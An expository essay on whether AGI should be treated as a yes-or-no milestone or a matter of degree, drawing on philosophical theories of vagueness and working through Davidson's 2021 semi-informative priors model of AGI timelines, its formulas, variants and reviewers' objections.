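# AGI as a yes-or-no milestone or a matter of degree, and what the choice does to trial-based forecasts

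## What it means for AGI to be a yes-or-no event or a matter of degree

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system whose abilities are about as broad as a person's, unlike programs that do a single job, such as playing chess or reading X-rays. Definitions differ a good deal, but people still forecast its arrival. Some forecasters treat each year, or each increase in research effort or computing power, as a trial that either produces AGI or fails to. Davidson's 2021 model, for example, treats each year as a trial. A trial-based forecast needs AGI to be a binary outcome, one that either happens or doesn't. Many researchers instead think of AGI as a graded property, which a system can have to a greater or lesser extent. In a 2025 proposal summarised in *Defining AI Agents* (2026), for example, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected to an earlier scheme that sorted systems into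 "narrow" and "general", and replaced it with five levels of generality.

Suppose that in 2031 a company releases a system that does 90% of office tasks as well as a competent employee. It drafts contracts, reconciles accounts and answers customers. It fails at the other 10%, which include running a project for six months without losing track of it. A forecaster who has been counting years as trials now has to decide whether to record 2031 as a success or a failure.

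### Whose definition

Whether AGI is a yes-or-no event or a matter of degree depends on the definition, and the best-known definitions fall into a few families. Economic definitions are based on the work a system can do. OpenAI's mission statement, quoted in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Cognitive definitions compare a system's mental abilities with a person's. *A Definition of AGI* (Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025) sets the standard at the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult across ten domains, such as reasoning and memory. Benchmark definitions name concrete tests in advance and count a system as AGI once it passes them. Forecasting platforms tend to use benchmark definitions because they cannot resolve a question without criteria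 that somebody can check, as *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) points out.

The 2031 system might well pass the economic test, if "most" means more than half and office work can stand in for all valuable work. It would probably fail the cognitive test because of its memory, and it could either pass or fail the benchmarks.

In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) tested a real claim, that current generative systems already are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, against five families of definition. Only the family based on task performance supported the claim. Three did not, and the economic family gave no verdict for lack of evidence that the systems replace labour. A sixth, sceptical position gave no yes-or-no answer. One person chose the definitions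 and did all the scoring, on evidence from 2024 and 2025, so the tally deserves little weight. The pattern behind it is more solid. Aguilera Briones notes that when a research team announced "sparks" of AGI in an early frontier model in 2023, people largely agreed about what the model did but argued over whether it counted as AGI.

### Three questions that come apart

Disputes about whether AGI is "binary" tend to mix up three questions. Does the concept of AGI have a sharp boundary? Does capability rise smoothly or in jumps? Could observers tell that a system had reached AGI?

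Whether a change is gradual and whether it has a sharp threshold are separate questions. Water at sea level warms smoothly but boils at a definite point, about 100 °C, so smooth growth is no argument against a real threshold. Baldness has no sharp boundary, however the hair is lost. A man who loses his hair strand by strand over thirty years has no date on which he became bald. If he lost it all in a week of illness, the word "bald" would be no more precise, but he would have an approximate date because he passed so quickly through the stage where it was unclear whether he was bald.

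Something similar could happen with AI. If the best systems went from doing 40% of office tasks to 99.9% in a single release, few people would care that "AGI" lacks an exact boundary, and the release would count as a clear success in a trial-based forecast. A forecaster can therefore use yes-or-no trials without believing that the concept is sharp, as long as they expect large jumps.

People may not be able to tell when AI has reached AGI. Sarma and colleagues argue that a capability probably exists first inside the company that built it, and that laboratory tests may not establish that it exists, because benchmarks show performance on narrow tasks while the abilities that matter most are broad. If they are right, a trial could succeed while everyone outside the company records a failure.

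### Heaps and borderline cases

Philosophers call words without sharp boundaries vague. The central puzzle about such words is the paradox of the heap, or sorites, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) credits to Eubulides in the fourth century BC. One grain of wheat does not make a heap. If some number of grains does not make a heap, adding one more will not change that. So a million grains do not make a heap, which is absurd. The same argument applies to AGI. A system that does only one of ten thousand office tasks is not AGI, and learning one more task never turns a system that isn't AGI into one that is. So a system that does all ten thousand isn't AGI either. The argument fails somewhere, but it is hard to say at which step.

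The trouble comes from borderline cases, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* distinguishes two kinds. A case is relative when the question is clear but the means of answering it are incomplete. For example, a boy may be a borderline case of "obese" only because people are judging by eye, and his mother can perhaps settle it by working out his body mass index. A case is absolute when no possible method of inquiry could settle it, because the question itself is incomplete. The 2031 system can be borderline in both ways at once. More testing might show that it does 93% of office tasks rather than 90%, but no amount of testing will settle whether 93% is enough to count as AGI.

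What, then, is the status of the sentence "AGI arrived in 2031"? Fine (1975), in *Vagueness, Truth and Logic*, gave an influential answer. A vague sentence is true if it comes out true on every admissible way of making its words precise, false if it comes out false on every one, and otherwise neither. Admissible ways have to respect the clear cases: in Fine's example, they must all call Yul Brynner bald and Mick Jagger not bald, and they may differ over Herbert, who is in between. Suppose, to have some numbers, that the best system's share of office tasks rises from 55% in 2029 to 99% in 2033, and that any threshold from 70% to 99% is an admissible reading of "AGI". Three of those readings give these verdicts:

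| Threshold for "AGI" | 2029 (55%) | 2030 (75%) | 2031 (90%) | 2032 (96%) | 2033 (99%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% of tasks | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 95% of tasks | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| 99% of tasks | no | no | no | no | yes |

"AGI had arrived by 2029" is false on every reading, "AGI had arrived by 2033" is true on every reading, and "AGI had arrived by 2031" is neither true nor false. Yet "there was a year in which AGI arrived" is true on every reading, although the readings disagree about which year. The series of trials therefore succeeded, even though no particular trial was the success. Critics find it hard to accept that something can be true of some year or other without being true of any given year.

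The rival theories also have problems. Epistemicists, such as Timothy Williamson, hold that vague words have sharp boundaries but nobody can know where they are. On that view, 2031 was either a success or a failure, and the forecaster will never find out which. Even defenders of the theory grant that it is intuitively implausible. Degree theorists let a sentence be partly true, so "the 2031 system is AGI" might be true to degree 0.8, but they must then explain why the degree is 0.8 and not 0.7. A trial-based forecast needs outcomes that are both definite and visible. In borderline years, outcomes are definite but not visible under epistemicism, and neither definite nor visible under the other two theories.

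Égré (2026), in *Vagueness*, an entry in an encyclopedia of cognitive science, describes a way to handle this with probabilities. "Tall" means "taller than *t*", where *t* is left open, and someone who judges that Safia is tall is uncertain about both her height and *t*. A forecast of AGI can mix the same two uncertainties. One forecaster gives 50% for 2031 because the systems may or may not reach 90% of office tasks by then. Another is sure they will, but gives 50% because 90% may or may not count as AGI. The forecasts look identical, but test results can settle only the first forecaster's uncertainty. Stephen Schiffer, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, denies that the second kind of uncertainty obeys the ordinary rules of probability. If Ned is borderline old and borderline bald, Schiffer thinks people should be as confident that he is both as they are of each one separately,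 whereas two independent probabilities of one half would multiply to a quarter.

"AGI" is also harder to define than "tall". Height is a single scale, but "intelligent", as Égré notes, also leaves open which qualities matter and how to combine them. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that "human-level" has the same problem, because nobody has agreed which humans to compare against, what mix of tasks to use, or how much time and money each side gets. Even "90% of office tasks" depends on how the tasks are weighted. If the remaining 10% is done by senior staff who earn half of all wages, the system does 90% of the work measured by tasks but 50% measured by wages.

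### Fixing a threshold

A forecaster can dispose of much of this by decree. Pick a measure of capability, write *c(t)* for the best system's score in year *t*, and pick a threshold *θ* from which a system counts as AGI. The year of arrival is then

$$T(\theta) = \text{the first year } t \text{ in which } c(t) \ge \theta .$$

In the table, *T* is 2030 for a threshold of 70%, 2032 for 95% and 2033 for 99%. The two framings are compatible because a threshold turns a graded property into a yes-or-no outcome. Anyone who believes that AGI comes in degrees can still make or score a yes-or-no forecast once the threshold is fixed.

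Nobody can recover the scores from the verdicts. With the 99% threshold, systems that score 55%, 75%, 90% and 96% in four successive years all fail, and so do systems that score 10%, 10%, 11% and 11%.

Medical statisticians have long studied this loss, because doctors tend to split continuous measurements in two. Altman and Royston (2006), in *The cost of dichotomising continuous variables*, accept that labels such as "hypertensive" help in the clinic but warn that splitting the data has drawbacks in research. *Reporting recommendations for tumor marker prognostic studies (REMARK)* says that categories are needed for decisions but not for statistical analysis, and that using only two loses the most information. *Reporting methods in studies developing prognostic models in cancer* compares splitting a variable in two to discarding a third of the data, and objects that patients just either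 side of the cut-off get very different predicted risks. It criticizes even more strongly the practice of choosing the cut-off that makes the result look best. The one-third figure is about medical predictors and should not be applied to AGI forecasts. The warning about choosing a cut-off after seeing the results does seem to apply, since someone who defines "AGI" after seeing the latest scores can conclude either that it has arrived or that it hasn't.

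Whether any threshold is more than a convention remains in dispute. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, stipulating a cut-off strictly speaking changes the topic. For example, if we define "decapitate" as "remove a head", then a two-headed man who loses one head has been decapitated, but this answers a new question that only sounds like the old one. People judge such definitions by their simplicity, fit with existing usage and fruitfulness. Aguilera Briones takes this approach to AGI, following the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who recommended replacing a defective everyday concept with a more precise one built for a purpose. By that standard, a 95% threshold can be a good choice without being the correct one.

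Those who expect a real threshold think it might be a fact about the world rather than a choice of definition, like the temperature at which water changes state. One candidate is a system that can carry out all or nearly all of AI research itself, which Sarma and colleagues list as a separate definition of AGI. Such a system would speed up the development of its successors, and if progress changed pace abruptly at some level of automation, that level would be worth marking whatever it was called. Whether the change would be abrupt is an open empirical question. Sarma and colleagues also observe that AI systems already contribute to their own improvement in limited ways, and "nearly all" is itself imprecise.

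### Trials and a die

The probability theory behind a trial-based forecast is no harder than rolling a die until a six appears. Each roll is a trial. The chance that the next roll succeeds, given that all the earlier ones failed, is the conditional probability of success, and for a fair die it stays at one sixth however long the run of failures. The probability that a six has turned up by roll *n* is one minus the chance that all *n* rolls failed:

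$$P(\text{six by roll } n) = 1 - \left(\tfrac{5}{6}\right)^{n}$$

This gives 17% for one roll, 52% for four and 84% for ten. In a forecast, years take the place of rolls, and the result is the probability of arrival by a date. The chance may differ from year to year, so the general form is

$$P(\text{AGI by year } n) = 1 - (1-p_1)(1-p_2)\cdots(1-p_n)$$

where each *p* is the conditional probability of success for that year. A steady 2% a year comes to 33% over twenty years.

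Failing to roll a six changes the estimated chance of a six on the next roll only when the kind of die is unknown. Suppose a bag holds one fair die and one with no six on it, and someone draws one without looking. The chance of a six on the first roll is one in twelve, or 8.3%. After ten rolls without a six, the chance that the die is fair has dropped from 50% to about 14%, and the chance of a six on the next roll has dropped to 2.3%. This drop is the failure update, and forecasters who use trials apply the same reasoning to the years that have passed without AGI.

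The comparison with a die is weak in two ways. The result of a roll is clear, whereas the 2031 system may be a borderline case. Repeated rolls also make no progress toward a six, while a system that does 96% of office tasks seems much closer to 99% than one that does 10%. In the table, the best system went from 75% of office tasks in 2030 to 90% in 2031. If the threshold is 70%, the series ended in 2030. If it is 99%, 2031 counts as another failure, and a forecaster who records only yes or no has to lower the estimate for 2032 despite the progress made in 2031.

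## Davidson's 2021 model, in which each year succeeds or fails

In *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021), Tom Davidson estimated the probability that somebody builds AGI by the end of 2036. He worked at Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving. He imagines a person who went into isolation in 1956, the year of the Dartmouth workshop, which most people treat as the start of AI research. Once a year this person gets a message giving the number of AI researchers, the computing power they use, and a yes or no on whether AGI exists yet. By the start of 2021, every answer has been no. Davidson asks how likely this person should think AGI is by the end of 2036.

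Davidson defines AGI as one or more programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. A collection of narrow systems qualifies if together they cover the tasks. The bar is high, but parts of the definition are matters of degree. "Virtually any" allows some exceptions, though nobody has fixed how many. Cost also varies by degree. A system that could do everything at twice the price of human labour would count as a failure, then as a success once its running costs halved, even if it had gained no new abilities.

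The model has four inputs:

- the first-trial probability, which is the chance of success on the first trial, before anyone has seen a failure
- the number of virtual successes, which sets how fast failures lower the estimate
- the start-time, from which failures begin to count (1956 in the main version)
- the definition of a trial, which in the simplest version is one calendar year of AI research

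### Laplace's rule

The model grew out of a calculation by Pierre-Simon Laplace, who asked how confident someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if all they know is that it has risen on each of the last *N* days. He assumed that the sun has the same unknown chance of rising every day, and that before the first sunrise every value of that chance from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Bayes's theorem then gives a probability of (*N* + 1)/(*N* + 2) that it will rise tomorrow. You get the same answer if you add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the real observations and take the fraction that are successes.

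The record for AGI is 64 failures from 1956 to 2020. Adding the imaginary success and the imaginary failure makes one success in 66 observations, so the chance of AGI in the next year is 1/66, or 1.5%. This yearly chance shrinks a little with each further failure, and the total chance of AGI over the sixteen years to 2036 is about 20%.

Davidson rejects this figure because Laplace's rule starts with too high a probability. Before any research has taken place, the rule has only the two imaginary observations to go on, so it gives AGI a 50% chance in the first year of work and a 91% chance in the first ten. Anyone who knew how ambitious research projects usually go would have given much lower probabilities in 1956. The 64 failures lower the estimate a lot, but it is still too high because they are the only grounds for doubt that the rule takes into account. The early estimates also depend on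 the length of a trial. For the first decade, two-year trials give 83% and one-month trials give 99%, even though the research is the same.

The same fault affects the popular rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long again as it already has. Davidson imagines someone applying the rule to a building that has stood for a month. Nobody would expect the building to come down in another month, because people know how long buildings usually last.

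### The formula

Davidson keeps Laplace's method but changes the imaginary observations. Suppose there are *v* virtual successes, and enough virtual failures to make the first-trial probability 1/*g*. That takes *vg* imaginary observations in all. After *n* real failures, *v* out of *vg* + *n* observations are successes, so the chance that the next trial succeeds is

$$P(\text{next trial succeeds}) = \frac{v}{vg+n} = \frac{1}{g + n/v}$$

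Laplace's rule is the case in which *g* is 2 and *v* is 1. The number of virtual successes measures how firmly someone holds the initial estimate, so it doesn't have to be whole. If the first-trial probability is 1/100, fifty failures bring the estimate down to 1/105 with ten virtual successes, 1/150 with one, 1/200 with half of one and 1/600 with a tenth. Davidson thinks a tenth gives far too large a fall, because fifty years of failure are not very surprising to someone who expected a 1% chance each year. He thinks ten gives too small a fall, because the estimate would still be 1/110 after a hundred failures, even though such a run had only about a 37% chance of happening. He prefers values between a half and one, and mostly uses one.

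With one virtual success the chance over several trials has a simple form. The next trial fails with probability (*g* + *n* − 1)/(*g* + *n*), the one after it with probability (*g* + *n*)/(*g* + *n* + 1), and so on. To get the chance that all of the next *m* trials fail, multiply these together. Each numerator after the first cancels the denominator before it:

$$\frac{g+n-1}{g+n}\times\frac{g+n}{g+n+1}\times\cdots\times\frac{g+n+m-2}{g+n+m-1}=\frac{g+n-1}{g+n+m-1}$$

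The chance of at least one success is one minus this:

$$P(\text{success within the next } m \text{ trials}) = \frac{m}{g+n+m-1}$$

Davidson's central estimate of the first-trial probability is 1/300. After 64 failures, and with sixteen trials left, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 16/(300 + 64 + 16 − 1), which is 16/379, or 4.2%. Replacing 300 with Laplace's 2 gives 16/81, the same 20% as before.

In the formula, how much the failures lower the yearly chance of success depends on the starting estimate. Starting from 1/300, 64 failures lower it to 1/364, a fall of about 18%. Starting from Laplace's 1/2, they lower it to 1/66, a fall of 97%. Someone who always thought AGI would be hard to build therefore learns little from the failures so far. This is why Davidson distrusts the argument that decades of failure make AGI very unlikely soon. In his model, the failures tend to rule out forecasts above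 about 15% for 2036, but they don't by themselves justify going below 5%. Someone who forecasts 1% must either have believed from the outset that AGI would take many centuries or be relying on evidence from outside the model.

The possibility that AGI can't be built makes a modest difference to the forecast. If someone starts with a 20% probability that AGI is impossible, and otherwise uses a first-trial probability of 1/300, the 64 failures raise the probability that it is impossible to 23%, and the forecast for 2036 drops from 4.2% to 3.2%. With a first-trial probability of 1/10, the same failures would raise it to 67%. Davidson takes this as a sign that 1/10 is too high, since it would be odd to become so sure that AGI is impossible after one working lifetime.

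### Where the 1/300 comes from

The forecast depends mainly on the first-trial probability, and Davidson calls all his arguments for a value "fairly weak". He compares AGI with four groups of cases. The one he trusts most consists of ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field set out to build. He lists eleven, which took a median of 75 years. The list leaves out projects that failed, so his estimates from this group range from a conservative 1/300 to an optimistic 1/50.

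The other groups mostly give upper limits. Inventions that transformed work and society are rare (he counts the Neolithic and Industrial Revolutions), which suggests a value below 1/130. If scientists are now working on about ten transformative technologies, a value above 1/100 for each would imply more breakthroughs per decade than he finds believable. Each year, mathematicians solve about one in 170 notable open conjectures. That figure rests on the best data of the four groups, but he doubts that building AGI is much like proving a theorem.

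Davidson settles on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100 for the chance of success in the first year of research. His central value, 1/300, implies a 25% chance of AGI within the first century of research and an even chance within the first 299 years. The ends of the range give a 1.5% and an 8.9% chance of AGI by 2036, and the central value gives 4.2%. The start date matters less. Counting failures only from 2000, when computing power comparable to a human brain's first became affordable, raises the central forecast to 4.8%. Starting in 5000 BC lowers it to 0.22% if a year in ancient Egypt counts as much as a year in a modern laboratory. When Davidson instead weights each year by population, economic growth or technological progress, the seven millennia before 1956 count as 139 to 220 trials, and the forecast is about 3%.

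### More trials in a year

Calendar years treat 1960 and 2020 alike, though far more people were working on AI in 2020. Davidson therefore tries a second definition, in which a trial is a 1% increase in the total number of researcher-years that the field has ever put in. He gets there from a standard economic model of research. Let *A* be the level of AI technology, *L* the number of researchers and *R* the total of their work so far. If

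$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta L A^{\phi}, \qquad \phi < 1$$

then *A* is proportional to *R* raised to the power 1/(1 − *φ*). Here *δ* is a constant, and *φ* measures how much earlier discoveries help or hinder later ones. When *φ* is one half, for example, *A* grows with the square of *R*, so each 1% of extra research raises the level of technology by about 2%. Davidson adds the assumption that every 1% rise in *A* has the same unknown chance of producing AGI, and it follows that every 1% rise in *R* does too.

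The number of researchers in American science and technology has grown by about 4.3% a year, which Davidson treats as typical. His preferred estimate for AI is 11%, so each calendar year of AI research contains about two and a half typical years' worth of trials. The 64 years to 2020 then count as roughly 160 typical years and the 16 years to 2036 as roughly 40, which gives 40/(300 + 160 + 40 − 1), or 8%. This matches his own result. The faster growth adds past failures as well as future trials, so the forecast doubles instead of rising two and a half times.

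In a third version, a trial is a 1% increase in the largest amount of computing power anyone has used to develop an AI system. The price of computation fell by eleven orders of magnitude between 1956 and 2020, and Davidson expected another hundredfold fall by 2036. He also expected developers to spend much more. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 cost about $4.6 million in computing, and he considered figures from $100 million to $100 billion for the largest project by 2036. The large number of trials in a short period raises the central estimate to 15%, though some of the increase comes from later start-times and from a model that caps the computing power AGI could need.

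The shorter Davidson, in *Report on Semi-Informative Priors*, gives these chances of AGI by 2036:

| What counts as a trial | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| A 1% rise in total researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| A 1% rise in the largest amount of computing power | 2% | 15% | 22% |
| All versions combined | 1% | 8% | 18% |

For his central combined estimate, Davidson gives each of the three definitions a weight of 30% and leaves 10% for the possibility that AGI is impossible. He then shifts the weights towards the versions that gave the highest chance of no AGI by 2020. If one version had given 50% and another 25%, for instance, equal weights would become two to one. The combined chance of AGI is 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Davidson sets most of the weights by intuition and says that precision beyond one significant figure is meaningless.

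### Six more failures

These refinements give the isolated person better information about how much work people are putting into AI, but the only result the person learns is still whether AGI has been achieved. Davidson deliberately excludes what AI systems can do, how fast they are improving, how they compare with people, what experts predict, and any estimate of how far research has progressed toward AGI. The person can't even rule out AGI within two years on the grounds that current systems are nowhere near it.

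If 2026 ends without AGI by Davidson's definition, there will have been 70 failures, with ten trials left before 2036. The simplest version of the model then gives 10/(300 + 70 + 10 − 1), or about 2.6%. (This is arithmetic with Davidson's formula, not a forecast he made.) Most of the drop from 4.2% comes from having ten trials left instead of sixteen. The estimated chance for a single year barely changes, from 1/364 to 1/370.

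AI systems improved greatly between 2021 and 2026, but the model counts those years as six more failures. It would give the same result if researchers had worked just as hard and made no progress.

In the earlier example of office systems, if only 99% of tasks counts as AGI, there have been 76 failures by the end of 2032, and the chance of success in 2033 is 1/376, or 0.27%. That chance is the same whether the best system has climbed to 96% by then or has only gone from 10% to 11%. Most people who saw the scores would think AGI was near in the first case and far off in the second.

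Davidson lists among the weaknesses of his approach that it excludes evidence about how close AGI is. "For some," he writes, "this is the most important evidence we have." He also says that his near-term figures are too high, because the best systems of the time were much less capable than AGI. He intends his forecast as a starting point, which people should raise or lower based on what they know about AI itself. The more they trust that knowledge, the less they should rely on the starting point.

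Davidson also advises against using his method when people can measure what fraction of the way they have come and how fast they are moving, because extrapolation then works better. His examples are the number of transistors on a chip and American GDP per person. Much of the disagreement over his model is therefore about whether progress toward AGI can be measured in the same way. In 2021 one could reasonably think it couldn't, since there was no agreed measure of general ability and the gap to human performance was wide. The case for ignoring measurements gets weaker as they improve, but it still has some force while people disagree about what to measure.

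Davidson offers one way to use some of this evidence. If the state of AI in 2021 makes it safe to rule out AGI before the end of 2025, the forecaster can count those years as failures in advance, which lowers the central estimate for 2036 from 8.0% to 4.6%. In the simplest version of the model, the same step lowers the estimate from 4.2% to 2.9%, by arithmetic. The central estimate falls more steeply, presumably in part because it combines versions of the model, and each failure also shifts weight away from those that gave AGI the best chance of arriving early.

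This method can only lower the forecast. A forecaster who judges that AI systems are far from AGI, which is a judgement of degree, can enter it as five failures. One who judges that they are close has no equivalent option, because the model can't count a success that hasn't happened, or half of one. A later start-time helps a little by removing old failures, but with a first-trial probability of 1/300, removing all 70 would only raise the ten-year forecast from 2.6% to 3.2% (arithmetic again). Anyone impressed by recent progress has to adjust the model's answer by hand.

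One of the academics who reviewed the report similarly objected that if AGI needs three breakthroughs, the parameters should change after each one, whereas the main model treats the years before and after a breakthrough the same way. The chance of success would also change if a government turned against AI research, or if one country attacked another to stop it from getting AGI first. Davidson accepts that a constant chance per trial is unrealistic. He looked at versions in which AGI requires several achievements, and they give similar forecasts as long as he doesn't specify how many are already complete.

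### Smooth inputs and a graded outcome

The objection that AGI comes in degrees is different from the objection that Davidson's model divides continuous quantities (time, research and computing power) into chunks. Davidson answers the second objection well. He agrees that a continuous model would be cleaner in theory, but says that once the chunks are small, making them smaller doesn't change the forecast. For the versions based on research and computing power, he actually ran the calculations with increases of 0.01%, not 1%.

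The calendar version shows why. A first-trial probability of 1/300 means an even chance of AGI within 299 years. To say the same thing in months, someone needs an even chance within 3,588 months, which means a first-trial probability of 1/3,589. There have been 768 monthly failures, with 192 trials to come, so the forecast for 2036 is

$$\frac{192}{3589+768+192-1}=\frac{192}{4548}=\frac{16}{379}$$

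The answer is again exactly 4.2%. Laplace's rule fails this test because it gives the first trial a 50% chance of success, however short the trial is.

Shorter trials don't help when the outcome is a matter of degree. If a forecaster can't decide whether 2031 was a success in the office example, switching to monthly trials gives them twelve disputed results instead of one. Davidson's calculation shows that it doesn't matter how finely he divides the work, but it doesn't specify what the work has to achieve.

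Davidson comes closest to the problem of degrees when he asks whether his method would give the same forecast for a different goal, such as superintelligence or a program that plays chess like a grandmaster. He replies that it needn't, because a different goal calls for different comparisons and so for a different first-trial probability. But those comparisons involve vague words such as "ambitious" and a lot of personal judgement, and he admits that small changes in the definition of AGI might not change the numbers he would choose.

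This fault mattered little in 2021. Davidson thought reasonable people could differ from his first-trial probability by a factor of three or more, and the difference between "95% of tasks" and "99% of tasks" is trivial by comparison. No system was near either standard, so every year was a failure on both. The fault matters more as systems get close, because forecasters with different thresholds then record different results. Yet they may all have started with the same first-trial probability of 1/300, because their comparisons with past technologies didn't distinguish between the standards.

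Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, published a visual guide to the model, *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022). A reader who commented on the copy on the forum LessWrong was willing to accept part of the model at its level of abstraction, apart from "quibbles" over whether an outcome really is AGI or only has "some degree of AGI-ness". The reader objected mainly to the idea of a first trial, arguing that AI research has no clear-cut first trial, so it makes no sense to give one a probability, let alone to base the chance of all later trials on it.

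The commenter seems to have ranked the two problems the wrong way round. As the calculation in months shows, the model doesn't depend on what happened in one particular first year. The first-trial probability is a convenient way of stating how long someone expected AGI to take, and Davidson could have said "an even chance within 299 years" instead. It may still be a bad estimate, and it is fair to criticize the thin evidence behind it. The "degree of AGI-ness", which the commenter treats as the lesser problem, is harder to remove, because however the 1/300 is stated, the forecaster still has to answer yes or no at the end of each year.

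Robin Hanson, an economist who reviewed the report before publication, begins *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2020) by saying that an ideal mathematical paper states its assumptions in the opening pages, so a trusting reader can skip the rest, while other papers scatter their key assumptions and readers have to search for them. Davidson introduces the yes-or-no outcome near the front, in his description of the isolated person, but his fullest discussion of what happens when the definition shifts is in an appendix, where many readers will miss it.

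### Trials as an unknown amount of work

A more basic objection is that AI research isn't a series of independent attempts, because researchers build on earlier work and nobody could have stumbled on AGI in 1957. Davidson discusses this at most length in his reply to the philosophers Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser, who reviewed the report together, and he summarises his answers in the report. One answer is to start counting later, for example in 1966, if there was no hope of success in the first ten years. He concedes that this is crude, because the chance wouldn't jump from zero on a given date. Another is to use the versions of the model that require several achievements, in which the chance of AGI starts very low and rises over some decades.

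Davidson's main defence, in Appendix 12, is that the trials are not essential to his model. They are one way to produce a probability distribution over the total time, research or computing power that AGI requires, and he could have written down that distribution directly.

The point is general. Let *R* be the unknown amount required, in whole units of years or anything else. Given any distribution over *R*, the chance that unit *k* brings success after all the earlier ones have failed is

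$$p_k = \frac{P(R=k)}{P(R\ge k)}$$

Going the other way, any series of such chances gives a distribution over *R*:

$$P(R=k) = (1-p_1)(1-p_2)\cdots(1-p_{k-1})\,p_k$$

If the chances of success are so small that the failures could go on for ever, the leftover probability is the chance that no amount is enough.

A job might need one, two, three or four years, each equally likely. The chance of finishing in the first year is 1/4. If the job isn't done by then, three possibilities remain, so the chance for the second year is 1/3. For the third it is 1/2, and in the fourth year success is certain. Even if the work is steady bricklaying, with no chance event each year, the forecast has exactly the form of a series of trials. Starting from the chances 1/4, 1/3, 1/2 and 1, the formula gives a probability of 1/4 for each length. Each failure raises the chance for the next year because the job's length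 has a known upper limit. Davidson's distribution has no such limit, so each failure lowers the chance for the next year.

With one virtual success, his distribution comes down to a single line:

$$P(R>n) = \frac{g-1}{g+n-1}$$

For *g* = 300, the chance that AGI needs more than 64 years of research is 299/363, and the chance that it needs more than 80 is 299/379. Given that 64 years weren't enough, the chance that 80 will be is 1 − 363/379, which is again 4.2%. This calculation doesn't require the years to be independent attempts.

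Even if the trials are only a device, the shape of the distribution still has to be justified, since a different shape might give a different forecast. Davidson tested this by keeping the first-trial probability at 1/300 and changing how the later probabilities behave. If the yearly chance doesn't fall after failures, the forecast for 2036 is 5.2% instead of 4.2%. If, as seen from 1956, AGI is equally likely to arrive in each year from then to 2036, the forecast is 5.3%. With a first-trial probability of 1/100, the forecasts vary more, from 8.9% to 16%. He concludes that other reasonable shapes would change the answer by less than a factor of two, though he calls his argument inconclusive. He can think of one exception, a distribution that makes AGI especially likely or unlikely between 2020 and 2036, but he sets it aside because nobody in 1956 had reason to single out those years.

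Appendix 12 answers part of the objection about degrees. Failed trials, unlike failed rolls of a die, can bring researchers closer to success. Capability can rise smoothly and pass the threshold when the total amount of work reaches *R*. Davidson's argument for counting researcher-years assumes something like this, since the level of technology *A* rises gradually and AGI arrives when *A* reaches some unknown level. In the earlier example, *R* is the amount of work needed for the best system to reach the threshold *θ*.

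But *R* is undefined until someone chooses *θ*. The amount of work needed for 70% of office tasks is different from the amount needed for 99%, so each threshold has its own distribution. The equivalence turns a question about trials into a question about a required amount, and both versions assume that the threshold has already been chosen.

It also doesn't supply the missing evidence. At the end of each year without AGI, the isolated person learns only that *R* is greater than the work done so far. Somebody who can watch the scores rise from 55% to 75% to 90% learns much more about *R*, and may well have grounds to think AGI is especially likely in the next few years. Davidson was right to set this exception aside for a person with only the yearly messages, but forecasters who can test the systems can get this further evidence.

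The office example shows how much the choice of threshold can matter. At the end of 2030, the best system does 75% of the tasks. A forecaster with a 70% threshold says that AGI has arrived. One with a 99% threshold and a first-trial probability of 1/300 gives AGI a 6/379 chance, or 1.6%, of arriving by 2036. A third thinks both thresholds are equally good readings of "AGI" and averages the two probabilities to get about 51%, though some philosophers would say nobody should average them. Moving the first-trial probability across Davidson's whole preferred range, from 1/1000 to 1/100, raises the second forecaster's probability only from 0.6% to 3.4%.

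## Models that split AGI into parts and count how many are done

In his main model, Davidson treats AGI as a single thing that researchers either have or haven't built, although his definition (virtually any cognitive task) reads more like a list. He points out that many definitions do, since AGI might mean automating driving, teaching and consulting, or reaching human level in vision, language and planning. So he also tries a conjunctive model, in which AGI arrives when the last of several separate achievements is complete.

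Davidson treats each part as he treated AGI as a whole, with its own series of yearly trials starting in 1956. For simplicity, he gives every part the same first-trial probability and one virtual success. Researchers can finish the parts in any order. He assumes the parts are independent, so finishing one gives no information about how hard the others are.

### A yearly chance that rises and then falls

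If the first-trial probability for a part is 1/*g*, the formula for a run of trials gives a chance of *N*/(*g* + *N* − 1) that researchers finish that part within *N* years. For *k* independent parts, multiply the chances together:

$$P(\text{all } k \text{ parts within } N \text{ years}) = \left(\frac{N}{g+N-1}\right)^{k}$$

If each part were as hard as the whole of AGI is in the main model, adding parts would make AGI arrive later. To separate the effect of having more parts from the effect of AGI being harder, Davidson keeps the chance of AGI within the first 100 years at about 25%, which is what the main model gives with a first-trial probability of 1/300. Each part must then be easier than the whole, with a first-trial probability of 1/100 if there are two parts and 1/17 if there are ten.

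With two parts, AGI can arrive in the first year only if researchers finish both at once, and the chance of that is 1/100 × 1/100, or one in 10,000. Later on, they may well have finished one part already, and then they need only one more success. This pushes the yearly chance up. Meanwhile, each year without AGI is evidence that whatever remains is hard, which pushes the chance down. The first effect is stronger for about seventy years, and then the second takes over. The formula gives these chances of AGI in a single year, provided it hasn't arrived earlier:

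| Year of research | One part | Two parts |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.33% | 0.01% |
| 10th | 0.32% | 0.15% |
| 34th | 0.30% | 0.30% |
| 70th | 0.27% | 0.35% |
| 300th | 0.17% | 0.22% |

Davidson finds the rising chance of AGI more believable than the main model's pattern, because AGI surely had a better chance of appearing in 1970 than in 1957. *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* says the conjunctive version relaxes the assumption that each trial has the same chance of success. That is true for AGI as a whole, but each part still has its own constant, unknown chance.

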